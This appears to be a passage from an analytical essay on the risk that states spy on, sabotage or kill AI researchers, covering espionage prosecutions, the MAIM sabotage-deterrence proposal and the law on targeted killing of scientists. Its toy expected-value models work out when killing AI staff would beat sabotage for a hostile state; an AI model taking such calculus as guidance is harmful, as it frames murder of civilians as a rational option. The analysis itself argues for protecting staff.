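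Prosecution punishes the agent more than the sponsor. In February 2026 a federal grand jury charged three people in *United States of America v. Samaneh Ghandali* (2026) with conspiracy, twelve counts of theft or attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction. The case reportedly concerns Google, and the theft charges are for ordinary commercial theft rather than economic espionage for a foreign government, which is a separate offence. Such charges may deter an engineer with a career and family in California, but they do much less to deter an official abroad, who can recruit someone else.

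Governments can also try to limit what others do with stolen information. Obama and Xi did this for business secrets in 2015, but left ordinary political espionage alone. A similar distinction could apply to AI. TA419's interest in export controls would count as political espionage, while stealing a model and handing it to a domestic company would not. But the boundary is harder to draw for AI than for most products, because a stolen model might be equally useful to an army and a company.

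### The responses to Salisbury and SolarWinds

Two Russian operations show how differently governments can respond to violence and spying. On 4 March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter with a nerve agent. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after contact with the same poison. Russia denied responsibility, but British authorities charged Russian military intelligence officers.

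Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats within days. Twenty-eight other countries and NATO followed, bringing the total to more than 150. The United States expelled 60 and closed the Russian consulate in Seattle. Russia expelled similar numbers in return.

The SolarWinds intrusion came to light in December 2020. Hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to network software made by SolarWinds, a Texas company. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the update, and the hackers then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. In April 2021 the United States formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, expelled ten Russian diplomats and sanctioned six Russian technology firms. It also restricted American banks from buying new Russian government debt. President Biden said he could have gone further but had chosen to be proportionate. Russia denied involvement and expelled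 ten Americans.

The American figures are the fairest comparison because both come from the same government. It expelled six times as many people over an attempted murder in another country as over a vast intrusion into its own. The overall response to Salisbury was more than 15 times as large. These numbers fit the idea that states tolerate spying much more than violence.

But comparing the responses to Salisbury and SolarWinds can't establish this, because the cases differ in too many other ways. The Salisbury attackers used a banned chemical weapon in a public place and endangered bystanders, so the response was partly about the weapon. Different presidents were in office, and the measures of April 2021 also answered Russian interference in the 2020 election, so not all ten expulsions were necessarily about SolarWinds. Expulsions are also an incomplete measure of the response, since the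 limits on Russian debt may have mattered more to Moscow than losing another fifty diplomats would have.

Other cases, taken alone, suggest the opposite, that governments punish spying more severely than murder. In August 2019 a gunman killed a Georgian citizen of Chechen origin in a Berlin park, and a German court later found that the Russian state had ordered it. Germany expelled two diplomats that December and two more after the verdict in 2021, fewer in total than were expelled over SolarWinds. In 1971 Britain expelled 90 Soviet officials and barred another 15 from returning, mainly because so many were spies.

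The killing in Berlin also shows the limits of the response to Salisbury. Seventeen months after the largest collective expulsion of Russian officials in history, Russia was apparently still willing to murder someone in a major European capital. The expulsions may have prevented other attacks by removing officers who could have supported them.

These cases suggest that the size of a response depends heavily on who the victim was and how shocking the attack looked. The man killed in Berlin had fought against Russia, and few Germans had heard of him. A prominent engineer at an American company would probably attract much more sympathy, while a Chinese researcher who died quietly in a third country might get very little.

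### When spying leads to violence, and when it may prevent it

Spying can help an attacker find people. The best evidence from the technology industry is the case of Igor D'iu, a Russian national whom American authorities arrested in October 2026 (Miller, in *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine*). A grand jury charged him in November with acting as an unregistered Russian agent, conspiracy, interstate stalking and identity-document fraud (US Department of Justice, *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia*, 2026). He was in custody, and no court has convicted him.

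The indictment does not name the company whose employees D'iu allegedly watched, but Martin (2026), in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, says it is understood to be Palantir. D'iu's handlers allegedly gave him profiles of employees covering their relatives, careers and home addresses. Investigators say he checked who lived at some of the addresses and followed one woman for nearly 30 miles until she sought police help. He first told police he had wanted to ask her on a date. Later, he allegedly said his handlers had told him he was working for "the Motherland" and that the company was a target because it was helping Ukraine.

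The charges do not include planning to hurt anyone. The profiles also assessed employees' "strengths and weaknesses", which would be at least as useful for recruiting or blackmailing them as for attacking them. American officials described the conduct as attempted intimidation and harassment, which may have been part of its purpose. But a list of employees with confirmed addresses would save a later attacker much of the work. D'iu allegedly received three payments of $15,000, a small sum for a state.

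Cases from other fields strengthen the evidence that spying and violence are connected. Ukrainian authorities accused a drone plant worker of helping Russia find out when a missile strike would hit the most staff, and German investigators suspect two people of watching the head of a drone company before a possible attack. Neither case has yet been proven in court. A case from Iran is better established. In 2018 Israel took a large part of Iran's nuclear archive out of Tehran, and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, used the documents in a televised speech to identify Mohsen Fakhrizadeh as the head of the weapons programme. Attackers killed Fakhrizadeh two and a half years later. Israel had known about him for years, so the stolen documents probably weren't what made him a target, but they strengthened the public case against him.

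Because spying can precede an attack, its victims can easily mistake one for the other. The woman whom D'iu allegedly followed could not know what he wanted, and she had good reason to fear an attack. Computer intrusions create the same uncertainty, since a hacker who can read files may also be able to delete them or damage equipment. The political scientist Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that a state breaking into a rival's networks for defensive reasons can still look as if it is preparing to attack. The victim may then respond more harshly than the intruder expected.

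The Justice Department has described surveillance as intimidation, which shows how officials may see spying as a threat, perhaps correctly. But there is no public case in which a government used force because it mistook spying on an AI company for the start of an attack. A government that wants to avoid this mistake can look for signs that fit violence better than theft, such as someone taking an interest in a person's home but not their work. Companies can help by reporting surveillance of staff separately from attempts to steal data, since the two need different protection.

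Spying might also reduce the motive for violence, because a state that can read a rival's research may be able to catch up and has less need to slow the rival down. This follows from the rule above, which deducts I. If a company shuts out every spy, I falls to zero, and an attack that was worth −15 becomes worth +25 again. Better security against theft could therefore increase the danger to staff unless it also protects them.

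That possibility is only theoretical. No state is known to have decided against killing a scientist because it was already stealing the scientist's work, though such a decision would leave few traces. The theft of Iran's archive suggests that the effect depends on the attacker's aim. Israel learned a great deal from the documents, but it wanted to stop Iran's programme, not copy it, so the information did not remove its reason to use force. Spying is more likely to restrain a country that wants to catch up in AI than one that wants to keep its lead.

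Good intelligence about a rival's progress can also restrain an attacker by reassuring them, and the history here is more encouraging. Moe Berg let Heisenberg live in 1944 because he heard nothing alarming in the lecture. If the Allies had been unable to place anyone in the room, they would have had to decide based on the exaggerated fears of Heisenberg's former colleagues.

Berg's report was reassuring because Germany was far behind. An accurate report that a rival was close to a decisive breakthrough could be alarming, and a spy can also misunderstand what they hear. Executives discuss ambitious plans that never work, so a recording of one optimistic meeting might make a company look closer to success than it is. The proposal for mutual sabotage threats therefore depends on how well states can monitor one another's AI projects and interpret what they find. A state that watches a project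 for years can learn which of the developers' promises usually fail.

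## The proposal to deter AI dominance by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it concluded that the developers were about to achieve what they had promised, and that the expectation of sabotage could deter states from bidding for AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. Their proposal concerns attacks on machines, but a government that accepts the case for sabotaging a rival's computers may also consider attacking the people who program them.

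### The fear and the threat

MAIM is motivated by fear of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one country had ASI, it might invent weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and might even find a way around their nuclear deterrents. If the developers lost control of it, rival countries would suffer along with everyone else. A government that had fallen behind would therefore see a rival's ASI project as a threat to its survival, and promises of good behaviour would do little to reassure it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney finds it hard to imagine any promise the United States could make before gaining such an advantage that would still bind it afterwards.

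The paper arranges a rival's possible responses as a ladder that starts with spying and covert sabotage and then moves to open cyberattacks. Physical strikes on data centres come near the top, as a last resort before wider hostilities. The strategy is mostly deterrence by denial, since a state that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, because a company whose systems keep failing cannot finish its work, whoever is responsible.

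Deterrence is stable only if each state is willing to sabotage the other's AI projects and can see enough of them to distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want governments to discuss in advance what they would not tolerate, build data centres in remote places, and eventually accept inspections. They warn against hardening AI projects so heavily that a rival would take it as preparation for a breakout.

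Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat timing as a further condition. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. If a country needs a time b to advance secretly beyond what its rivals will accept, and the rivals need a time d to notice and e to disrupt the project, the threat works only if

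d + e < b

If d is three months and e is two, a country that could break out in four months would succeed before anyone stopped it. Governments could shorten d by letting each other monitor their projects, or lengthen b by dismantling some of their computing capacity, as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer "No" to the question of whether they are calling for attacks on other countries' AI projects, and present MAIM as a description of how states are likely to behave. But as Delaney points out, their paper argues both that MAIM is the default and that states should try to make it more stable and more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, writing that "disruption would clearly be warranted" if a rival had a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation on their own. A threat deters only if others believe it, so anyone who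 recommends this one has to accept that a government may someday carry it out.

### What the proposal says about staff

The paper's escalation ladder does not include physically harming researchers. It involves people mainly as sources of information and access. Rivals may watch what a company's scientists are working on, put pressure on researchers who travel, or use "extorted insiders" to interfere with a project. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post in favour of deterrence, notes that many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival nations, which would make some easier to pressure.

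Extortion requires a threat, such as revealing a secret or hurting a relative. The ladder therefore already includes coercing people, though it stops short of injuring them. The limit between threatening people and injuring them is less clear than one between people and machines, because when an insider refuses to cooperate, the extorter must decide whether to carry out the threat.

Delaney lists measures China might take against an American project, in ascending order of severity, and places "frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers" between unattributed sabotage of data centres and conventional missile strikes. He uses China as the attacker for simplicity, but says the roles could be reversed and that Russia may have more reason to attack than China because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. He does not recommend assassination or estimate its probability separately, but he thinks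 China is much less likely to take the more severe measures.

His order makes sense if it ranks the acts by how likely they are to start a war. A missile strike on American soil would be an open act of war, while a government might hope to deny responsibility for a murder. Many people would nonetheless consider the murder morally worse than a strike that destroyed an empty building and killed nobody. A state that considered only the risk of escalation could therefore resort to assassination before the strikes on data centres that the original paper discusses openly.

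### Reasons to stop at machines

The word "frequent" in Delaney's list points to a practical difficulty. He counts MAIM as working only if attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and one death would rarely do that. A longer campaign would be much harder to hide. If each killing has a 0.2 chance of attribution, independent of the others, the chance that investigators trace at least one of ten is

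1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The real figure could be higher, because a second death makes investigators re-examine the first. A state could perhaps avoid blame for one killing that achieved little, but it should expect to be blamed for a campaign large enough to have a significant effect.

A company can keep a failed training run quiet, but it could not hide the murder of an engineer, and the resulting outrage would also make retaliation more likely. Sabotage abroad can be illegal, but killing a civilian also violates the right to life.

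The threat of retaliation in kind also deters attacks on researchers, because the United States and China each have leading researchers whom they cannot hide. Officials might also wonder whether they would be targeted next. Sabotaging equipment also invites imitation, but a country can replace damaged computers with money and time.

Killing scientists would also defeat one of MAIM's purposes. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will push states towards inspections and enforceable agreements, and Delaney expects early, limited attacks to leave time for negotiation. A government that ruined a data centre can offer compensation as part of a settlement, but it would find it much harder to settle with a country whose scientists it had murdered. It would also need those scientists' colleagues for technical talks and inspections.

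### Pressures on that line

These reasons did not protect nuclear scientists in Iran, the best-known recent case of sabotage against a feared technology. Attackers killed scientists there in the same years that Stuxnet was destroying centrifuges, so damage to machines did not replace violence against people. Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear programme in September 2025, three months after Israel killed a group of the programme's senior scientists. Their comparison concerns American actions and does not endorse those killings. Iran was much less able to retaliate than China or the United States would be, so the case shows that killings could accompany sabotage under MAIM but is weaker evidence that they would.

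Better protection for equipment could make killing staff more attractive than sabotage. Suppose stopping a rival's project is worth 1,000 units to a state, and sabotage has a 0.5 chance of stopping it. With the earlier cost of 5 and expected punishment of 60, sabotage is worth 500 − 5 − 60 = +435. Killing key staff would only delay the project, which is worth 200. With the same chance of success, cost and expected punishment, killing is worth 100 − 5 − 60 = +35, so the state would choose sabotage. If the rival then hardens its data centres and cuts the chance of successful sabotage to 0.05, sabotage is worth 50 − 5 − 60 = −15, and the state would choose killing, which is still worth +35.

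Marginal deterrence, meaning a heavier penalty for harming people, could prevent this. If the victim's government would impose 400 units of harm for a killing instead of 200, the expected punishment rises to 120 and killing is worth 100 − 5 − 120 = −25 to the attacking state. The state would then do neither. A government that hardens its data centres should therefore protect the staff better at the same time and warn more clearly against harming them.

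Dispersed computing has a similar effect. A rival can easily find a large data centre but would struggle to disrupt a project spread over many smaller sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that progress also comes from better algorithms, which do not depend on any particular building. If the computers are scattered and only a few dozen people know the best ideas, those people may look like the weak point. Barnett and Scher ask what governments would do if controls on computing power stopped working, and one of their examples is "tracking relevant human experts". They mean this as a way to govern AI, which is very different from harming the experts, but a hostile government could use the same information to choose targets.

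Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the extreme centralisation needed to keep secrets would leave a national superintelligence project more vulnerable to a single military attack. Centralisation would also put many of the country's best researchers in one place, so a strike meant for the computers could kill them.

Such deaths could weaken restraint even if nobody intended them. Delaney recommends remote sites partly because strikes there would spare people who live in cities, but technicians and guards still work at those sites at night. A government that orders a strike knowing this has accepted some deaths in order to stop the project. An adviser could then argue that killing two chief scientists would take fewer lives than bombing a building with thirty workers inside. That argument is dangerous because the adviser may be right about the number of deaths. But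 it leaves out the outrage, the retaliation and the precedent, and it treats the scientists' deaths as a means to an end.

MAIM does not require sabotage to be attributed, which makes the line between attacking equipment and attacking people harder to enforce. If unattributed sabotage is an accepted part of the arrangement, governments will get used to suspicious accidents. A fire that kills three engineers could be an attack on them, an attack on their equipment that went wrong, or an electrical fault. Barnett and Scher ask how a state could demonstrate that its strikes would hit only data centres and not population centres. States would give up little by promising not to attack researchers, wherever they are, but MAIM as Hendrycks and his co-authors describe it includes no such promise.

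### Red lines and poor visibility

Critics argue that MAIM has no clear red line, because AI improves gradually and no single step has to look like a bid for dominance. A nuclear attack is a distinct event, but a company can add computers and train slightly larger models every month, which Delaney calls salami-slicing. Without a clear red line, researchers can't know which work to avoid.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the red line is "intelligence recursion", or fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from research in which AI assists people. They add that vague lines can deter too. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no one seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. Early, limited sabotage could also show a rival where the line is.

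Their reply works better for governments than for employees. A president can ask Beijing what it meant, but an engineer who automates one more part of the research process cannot know whether a foreign state will tolerate any further automation. The red line has also blurred since 2025. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the early stages of self-reinforcing AI progress are arguably visible already, because AI agents have become crucial to AI engineering. If they are right, a rival that interpreted the red line strictly would soon have to decide how much human involvement is enough to stay within it.

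Even a clear line is useless if states cannot see a rival approaching it. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a key assumption of the proposal is that states can monitor progress at some level of capability and stop it there. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary published by AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more and be harder to detect. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American counterparts, and senior American officials said it surprised them. A state could also make the opposite mistake and sabotage a project that was only preparing a national cloud computing service.

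Arnold recommends tracking more indicators, including algorithms, energy and talent. This would probably reduce mistakes, but it would also mean watching more closely who works on what. If several senior researchers moved to a secret project without explanation, that might become one of the best signs of a breakout, and the researchers would then appear to be causing the danger.

Barnett and Scher note that MAIM needs projects secure enough to keep terrorists out, but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not seek the highest level of cybersecurity, so that cyberattacks remain effective and states have less need for physical strikes. A company could follow that advice for its computers and still protect its staff fully if it stored their home addresses and travel plans more securely than its research.

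### Would sabotage deter anyone?

Rehman and two colleagues doubt that the threat of sabotage would be enough, in a commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is also what happens if it carries on and its rivals sabotage it. It might as well try. Let V be the value of success, F the cost of the project and q the chance that sabotage stops it. Continuing beats stopping if

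(1 − q) × V > F

If V is 1,000 and F is 50, the state will continue unless q is above 0.95. The prize is so large that even a 90% chance of failure would not deter it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because it could steer that state towards less dangerous methods and would force it to spend heavily on protection. In the example, if protection raises F to 150 and q stays at 0.9, the project is no longer worthwhile. But protection is meant to make sabotage harder, and if it lowers q to 0.8, the expected gain is 200 − 150 = +50, the same as before the state spent the money.

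The threatening state could add a penalty, such as trade sanctions, that applies only if the project continues. With F at 50 and q at 0.9, the expected gain from continuing is 100 − 50 = 50, so any certain penalty above 50 would deter. A ruthless government might consider threatening the project's leaders instead, since fear for their own safety could sway them even if the loss of a data centre would not. Even setting morality aside, sanctions are the better choice, because a government can lift them when the other side complies but cannot undo a killing.

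Sabotage may also become less effective with use. Barnett and Scher ask whether states would eventually run out of methods as each side discovered and blocked them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any deterrence of this kind to be temporary, since better algorithms and hardware would eventually let a country surpass today's most advanced AI without a huge data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja mostly accept that MAIM is a way to gain some years while states build something more stable. On that view, the norm against attacking researchers has to outlast the easy methods of sabotage, and states will be most tempted to break it once those methods stop working.

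Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubted that one country could get far enough ahead to justify threatening sabotage, partly because the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one.

### Early strikes and escalation

A government that fears a sudden breakthrough may not want to wait for proof. Arnold describes how this could feed on itself: each side suspects that the other will attack once it seems close to superintelligence, so each has a reason to attack first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal reason to think an AI race is less stable than a nuclear standoff. In its nuclear case, striking first becomes worthwhile when the value of victory exceeds

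V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where I is the cost of striking, π the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, and D the damage from retaliation if that fails. With I = 5, π = 0.1 and D = 1,000, the threshold is (5 + 900) / 0.1 = 9,050. Without retaliation D is zero, and the threshold drops to 50. The model treats the AI race as lacking a credible second strike, because whoever controls the first general AI would dominate everyone else. The risk of losing control of the AI does not replace the missing deterrent, since that disaster would also hit the country that waited.

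MAIM's defenders can answer that it does not need a second strike, because sabotage takes place before anyone has won. That is a good answer if the saboteur acts in time, but the need to act in time also gives the saboteur a reason to act early. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the race itself creates such pressure, and that MAIM's inspections and warnings would reduce it. They are probably right about the source. But a state that prepares to sabotage its rivals and tells them so also gives them something new to fear, especially before any inspections exist.

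Early sabotage could endanger people more than equipment. A project in its first months may consist of a few researchers, an idea and some rented computers. A state that wanted to stop the project then would have no dedicated data centre to disable and the least evidence that the project was dangerous. The Allies planned to kill Heisenberg out of much the same fear and ignorance.

The two sides disagree least about the objection that deterrence could lead to escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, states could deter them only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable between nuclear powers. They still do not reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they cannot say which risk is greater. In 2026 Rendall and colleagues found it hard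 to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". They add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely for now. That could change if an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, became evident, or if a crisis arose over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

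Delaney roughly estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect superintelligence in American hands to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it will then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplying these (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives his estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM will slow AI development. The same figures imply a 42 per cent chance of serious sabotage, and a 17 per cent chance that it happens and the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but they suggest that MAIM could be tried and fail. People who work on AI could be in most danger in that case, because both governments would be looking for harsher measures.

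### When AI does more of the research

Automated research changes what an attacker could gain by harming one person. The progress a project loses with a researcher depends on their share of the work, how long it takes to replace them, and how fast the project is moving:

lost progress = share × time to replace × speed

Suppose 200 people contribute equally to a project, and replacing one takes 20 weeks. Each person's share of the work is 0.005, so losing one person sets the project back 0.005 × 20 × 1 = 0.1 weeks. If AI then does 90 per cent of the work and the same 200 people share the rest, each person's share falls to 0.0005. But if the project also moves ten times as fast, losing one person still sets it back 0.0005 × 20 × 10 = 0.1 weeks at the old pace.

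If the company instead keeps only 20 people and the AI cannot proceed without their direction, each person's share is 0.05 and the loss is 0.05 × 20 × 10 = 10 weeks. AI could also speed up replacement, since a system that has read all of someone's notes and messages could brief a successor quickly. If that cuts the replacement time from 20 weeks to two, the loss falls to one week, still ten times what it was at the start. Partial automation can therefore make most researchers less attractive targets and a few of them more attractive.

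A rival's fear would also grow as a project approached MAIM's main red line, the point at which AI does all the research itself. If the last steps depended on a small group, the motive to attack its members could be strongest just before their work became unnecessary. This is an inference from the proposal, and no government is known to have reasoned this way.

Once AI could do all the research, killing a scientist would hardly slow it, because the know-how would be in models and code that a company can copy. A rival that wanted to stop the work would have to disable computers or cut off their electricity. But Barnett and Scher warn that breakout times may be very short for anyone who has such a system, even with limited computing power, and that states might have to delete these models and go back to weaker ones. If d + e is then longer than b, a rival could not rely on sabotage after the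 breakout began, and would have more reason to act while the research still depended on people.

Full automation could also shift the danger from researchers to the people who decide how the AI is used. A chief executive or a minister might be the only person able to pause a project, share it with other countries or use it against an enemy. An attacker would target that person to change a decision, so being replaceable would protect the decision-maker only if a successor was likely to decide the same way.

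Hendrycks and Khoja fear a recursion partly because human oversight would be minimal and the result might be beyond any state's control. A rival that shares this fear has a strong reason not to attack the people who supervise automated research. If it killed them and the AI kept working, it would have removed the people most able to notice a problem.

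## The laws against killing scientists and developers

International law already requires most of what a promise to spare AI researchers would contain, though Hendrycks and his co-authors do not ask states to make one. A state may not kill another country's scientists in peacetime, and in war most scientists are civilians, whom nobody may deliberately attack. States have still argued that particular killings fall outside the ban, and courts can rarely try the officials who order them.

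### The ban in peacetime

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another's territory or political independence. *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict*, an American military text, gives three exceptions: authorisation by the UN Security Council, consent from the state where the force occurs, and self-defence. Lawyers disagree about whether a single covert murder counts as "force" under the Charter. The answer makes little practical difference, because sending agents to kill someone in another country violates that country's sovereignty either way.

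The right to life belongs to the victim, so the victim's government cannot waive it by agreeing to the killing. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to take anyone's life arbitrarily. The United States, Russia, Israel and Iran have ratified it. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. The United States has long maintained that the treaty does not govern what it does abroad, where it would probably carry out any attack on a foreign developer. The European Court of Human Rights has been stricter. In 2021 it held Russia responsible for killing Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer, in London in 2006, and ordered Russia to pay his widow €100,000. Russia rejected the judgment and left the court's jurisdiction the next year.

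These rules apply to states. A company or a lone attacker is subject to national criminal law instead, as in the case over the attack on Altman's home.

The American ban on assassination applies only to US government employees and people acting on the government's behalf. *Assassination Ban and E.O. 12333* (Bazan, 2002) traces it to an executive order that President Ford issued in 1976 after allegations of abuses by the intelligence agencies. Ford forbade government employees to engage in "political assassination". President Carter extended the ban to anyone acting on the government's behalf and dropped the word "political". President Reagan kept Carter's wording in Executive Order 12333, and later presidents left it in place. The order gives foreign developers some assurance about what American officials may do to them, but it does not restrain Iran or China. A president can also change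 it at will, and none of these orders defines assassination.

W. Hays Parks, a senior Army lawyer, tried to fill that gap in the U.S. Army's *Executive Order 12333 and Assassination* (1989). He described assassination as, in general, the murder of a chosen person for political purposes. The victim can be a private citizen. Parks counted Bulgarian agents' 1978 killing of the defector Georgi Markov in London as an assassination, but not hijackers' 1985 murder of Leon Klinghoffer, an American cruise ship passenger. Both murders were political, but only Markov's was covert, and Parks thought covertness could be decisive when the victim was a private citizen. By that test, a state that secretly murdered a company's AI researcher in peacetime to weaken a rival would be committing assassination. Parks added that such a killing would break international law even if no executive order forbade it.

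### Self-defence as a way around the ban

Parks also described the main exception, which is self-defence. He wrote that the United States recognises self-defence against an actual use of force, an imminent one and a "continuing threat". In his view, a killing in self-defence is not assassination, so the executive order does not forbid it. An earlier Army legal opinion used the same reasoning for military force against terrorists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Killing of Terrorists Can Be Justified, Top Army Lawyer Says*. "Continuing threat" is by far the loosest of the three categories, because nobody can say exactly when such a threat begins or ends.

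Parks had in mind pirates, bandits and terrorist groups that had already used violence. An AI laboratory has attacked nobody, and Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A government that claimed self-defence against a rival's AI project would have to argue that the project would succeed, that the rival would then use the result to attack, and that only killing the developers could prevent the attack. Few lawyers would accept this argument, but a frightened government might still make it, since Israel made a similar one about a bomb that Iran had not yet built.

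Israel's prime minister described the June 2025 attack as an operation "to roll back the Iranian threat to Israel's very survival" (Articles of War, *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law*, 2025). Iran also claimed self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter when it fired back (Articles of War, *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense*, 2025). The 120 states of the Non-Aligned Movement condemned the Israeli attack, as international lawyers noted in an open letter (Völkerrechtsblog, *Striking Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, 2025).

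CERL, an American centre for ethics and the rule of law, defended the attack on different grounds. It argued that Israel did not need to show that an Iranian attack was imminent, because countries already at war need not wait to be attacked again. This argument depends on when the war began. Israel and Iran had exchanged strikes in October 2024, but in Articles of War's *Select IHL Issues Arising from the Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025), Marten Zwanenburg, a Dutch professor of military law, doubts that this conflict was still going on after more than six months without fighting. If wars continued through long quiet periods, a state could defend as attacks on an enemy many killings that would otherwise be murder.

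According to Trenta and Avramov, legal scholars mostly regard the status of targeted killing as settled, though some American and Israeli authors still argue that it is lawful. Trenta and Avramov also describe one scholar's theory of "plausible legality", in which states carry out controversial acts if they can find a plausible legal cover. The theory fits open killings better than covert ones, because a sponsor that denies involvement does not have to offer a legal argument. The law therefore restrains such a sponsor mainly by making exposure more damaging.

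### Civilians and combatants in war

In war, whether a killing is lawful depends mainly on whether the person killed was a combatant or a civilian. Lawyers call this the principle of distinction. It applies in addition to the Charter, so even a country lawfully defending itself must not attack enemy civilians.

Combatants are chiefly members of the armed forces. The enemy may attack them at any time, even in their sleep, unless they have surrendered, are in captivity or are too badly hurt to fight. Civilians lose their protection from attack only "for such time" as they take a direct part in hostilities. No treaty defines direct participation. The best-known attempt to define it is *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published in 2009 after years of meetings with experts.

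Under the ICRC's guidance, an act must meet three conditions to count as taking a direct part in hostilities. It must be likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, either in a single step or as an integral part of a specific operation. It must also be designed to help one side in the conflict by harming the other. Most disputes about scientists concern whether the harm is direct. A worker in an ammunition factory adds to an army's capacity but does not take a direct part, because somebody else has to fire the shells. A civilian who drives those shells to a gun at the front almost certainly does take a direct part.

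Under this guidance, civilians' protection from attack does not depend on how essential their work is. Civilians who supply food or ammunition far from the fighting keep their protection, even though an army cannot fight without these supplies. A civilian who serves as one of several lookouts at an ambush loses it, even if the others could have managed alone. Whether someone can be replaced therefore does not decide whether an attack on them is lawful, though it may matter a great deal to the attacker.

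The guidance is not binding, and the United States has rejected significant parts of it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) is looser and gives commanders many factors to weigh, including how close the work is to the fighting, its purpose, its military significance and whether soldiers traditionally do it. The result for factory workers is much the same, because making weapons far from the fighting generally does not count as direct participation.

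### The dispute over weapons scientists

Lawyers disagree more about weapons scientists. The ICRC treats scientific research and weapons design as indirect participation in hostilities unless they form part of a specific operation. But according to a footnote in its guidance, some experts doubted whether this could hold in extreme cases, such as nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War.

Parks, who had fewer doubts, suggested as a rule of thumb that a civilian may be open to lawful attack if the government excuses him from military service because he is worth more to the war effort in his civilian job. His main example was "civilian scientists occupying key positions in a weapons program" that a nation considers vital. He thought the staff of the Manhattan Project had been legitimate targets, and concluded that attacking such people in war "would not constitute assassination".

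Frazier reports the opposite, that Parks thought attacks on these scientists would violate the limits on assassination. The error may come from confusing the peacetime and wartime parts of the U.S. Army memorandum, since Parks did consider foreign citizens immune in peacetime.

Frazier also writes that the Manual defines scientists who work for or with the armed forces as combatants, but the sections on combatants and civilians in its December 2016 edition contain no such rule. They list as combatants members of the armed forces, militias and armed groups, people who take up arms against an invasion, and leaders with operational command. Scientists are therefore combatants if they belong to the armed forces, but not merely because they work with them. The Department of Defense counts people authorised to accompany the forces as civilians for this purpose. The Manual quotes Parks's rule of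 thumb only in a footnote to one of its many factors. The footnote mistakenly changes his statement that more than 90 per cent of the Manhattan Project's personnel were civilians to "more than 900".

Parks's rule would work badly for AI. In a long war, a government might exempt thousands of software engineers from conscription because it needed their work, and that exemption would then help to make them targets. Parks conceded that no treaty settled the question. *Memorandum of Law* (Parks, 1989), in the version printed by an Army journal, also quotes one group of experts who separated the general "war effort" from a "military effort", which covers civilian activities that are useful in attack or defence but do not directly cause damage. Much military AI research would fall into the second category, and Parks noted that experts disagreed about how far civilians could go before they became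 targets.

The killings of June 2025 revived the dispute. Michael Schmitt, an American law professor who took part in the ICRC's meetings, discussed them in *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2025). He would ask how critical a person's work is to the use of force. In his view, a nuclear weapon constrains an enemy merely by existing, so a scientist who knowingly helps to build one may be taking a direct part in hostilities before it is finished. He leaned towards considering the Israeli attacks lawful, but said he did not have enough facts to decide.

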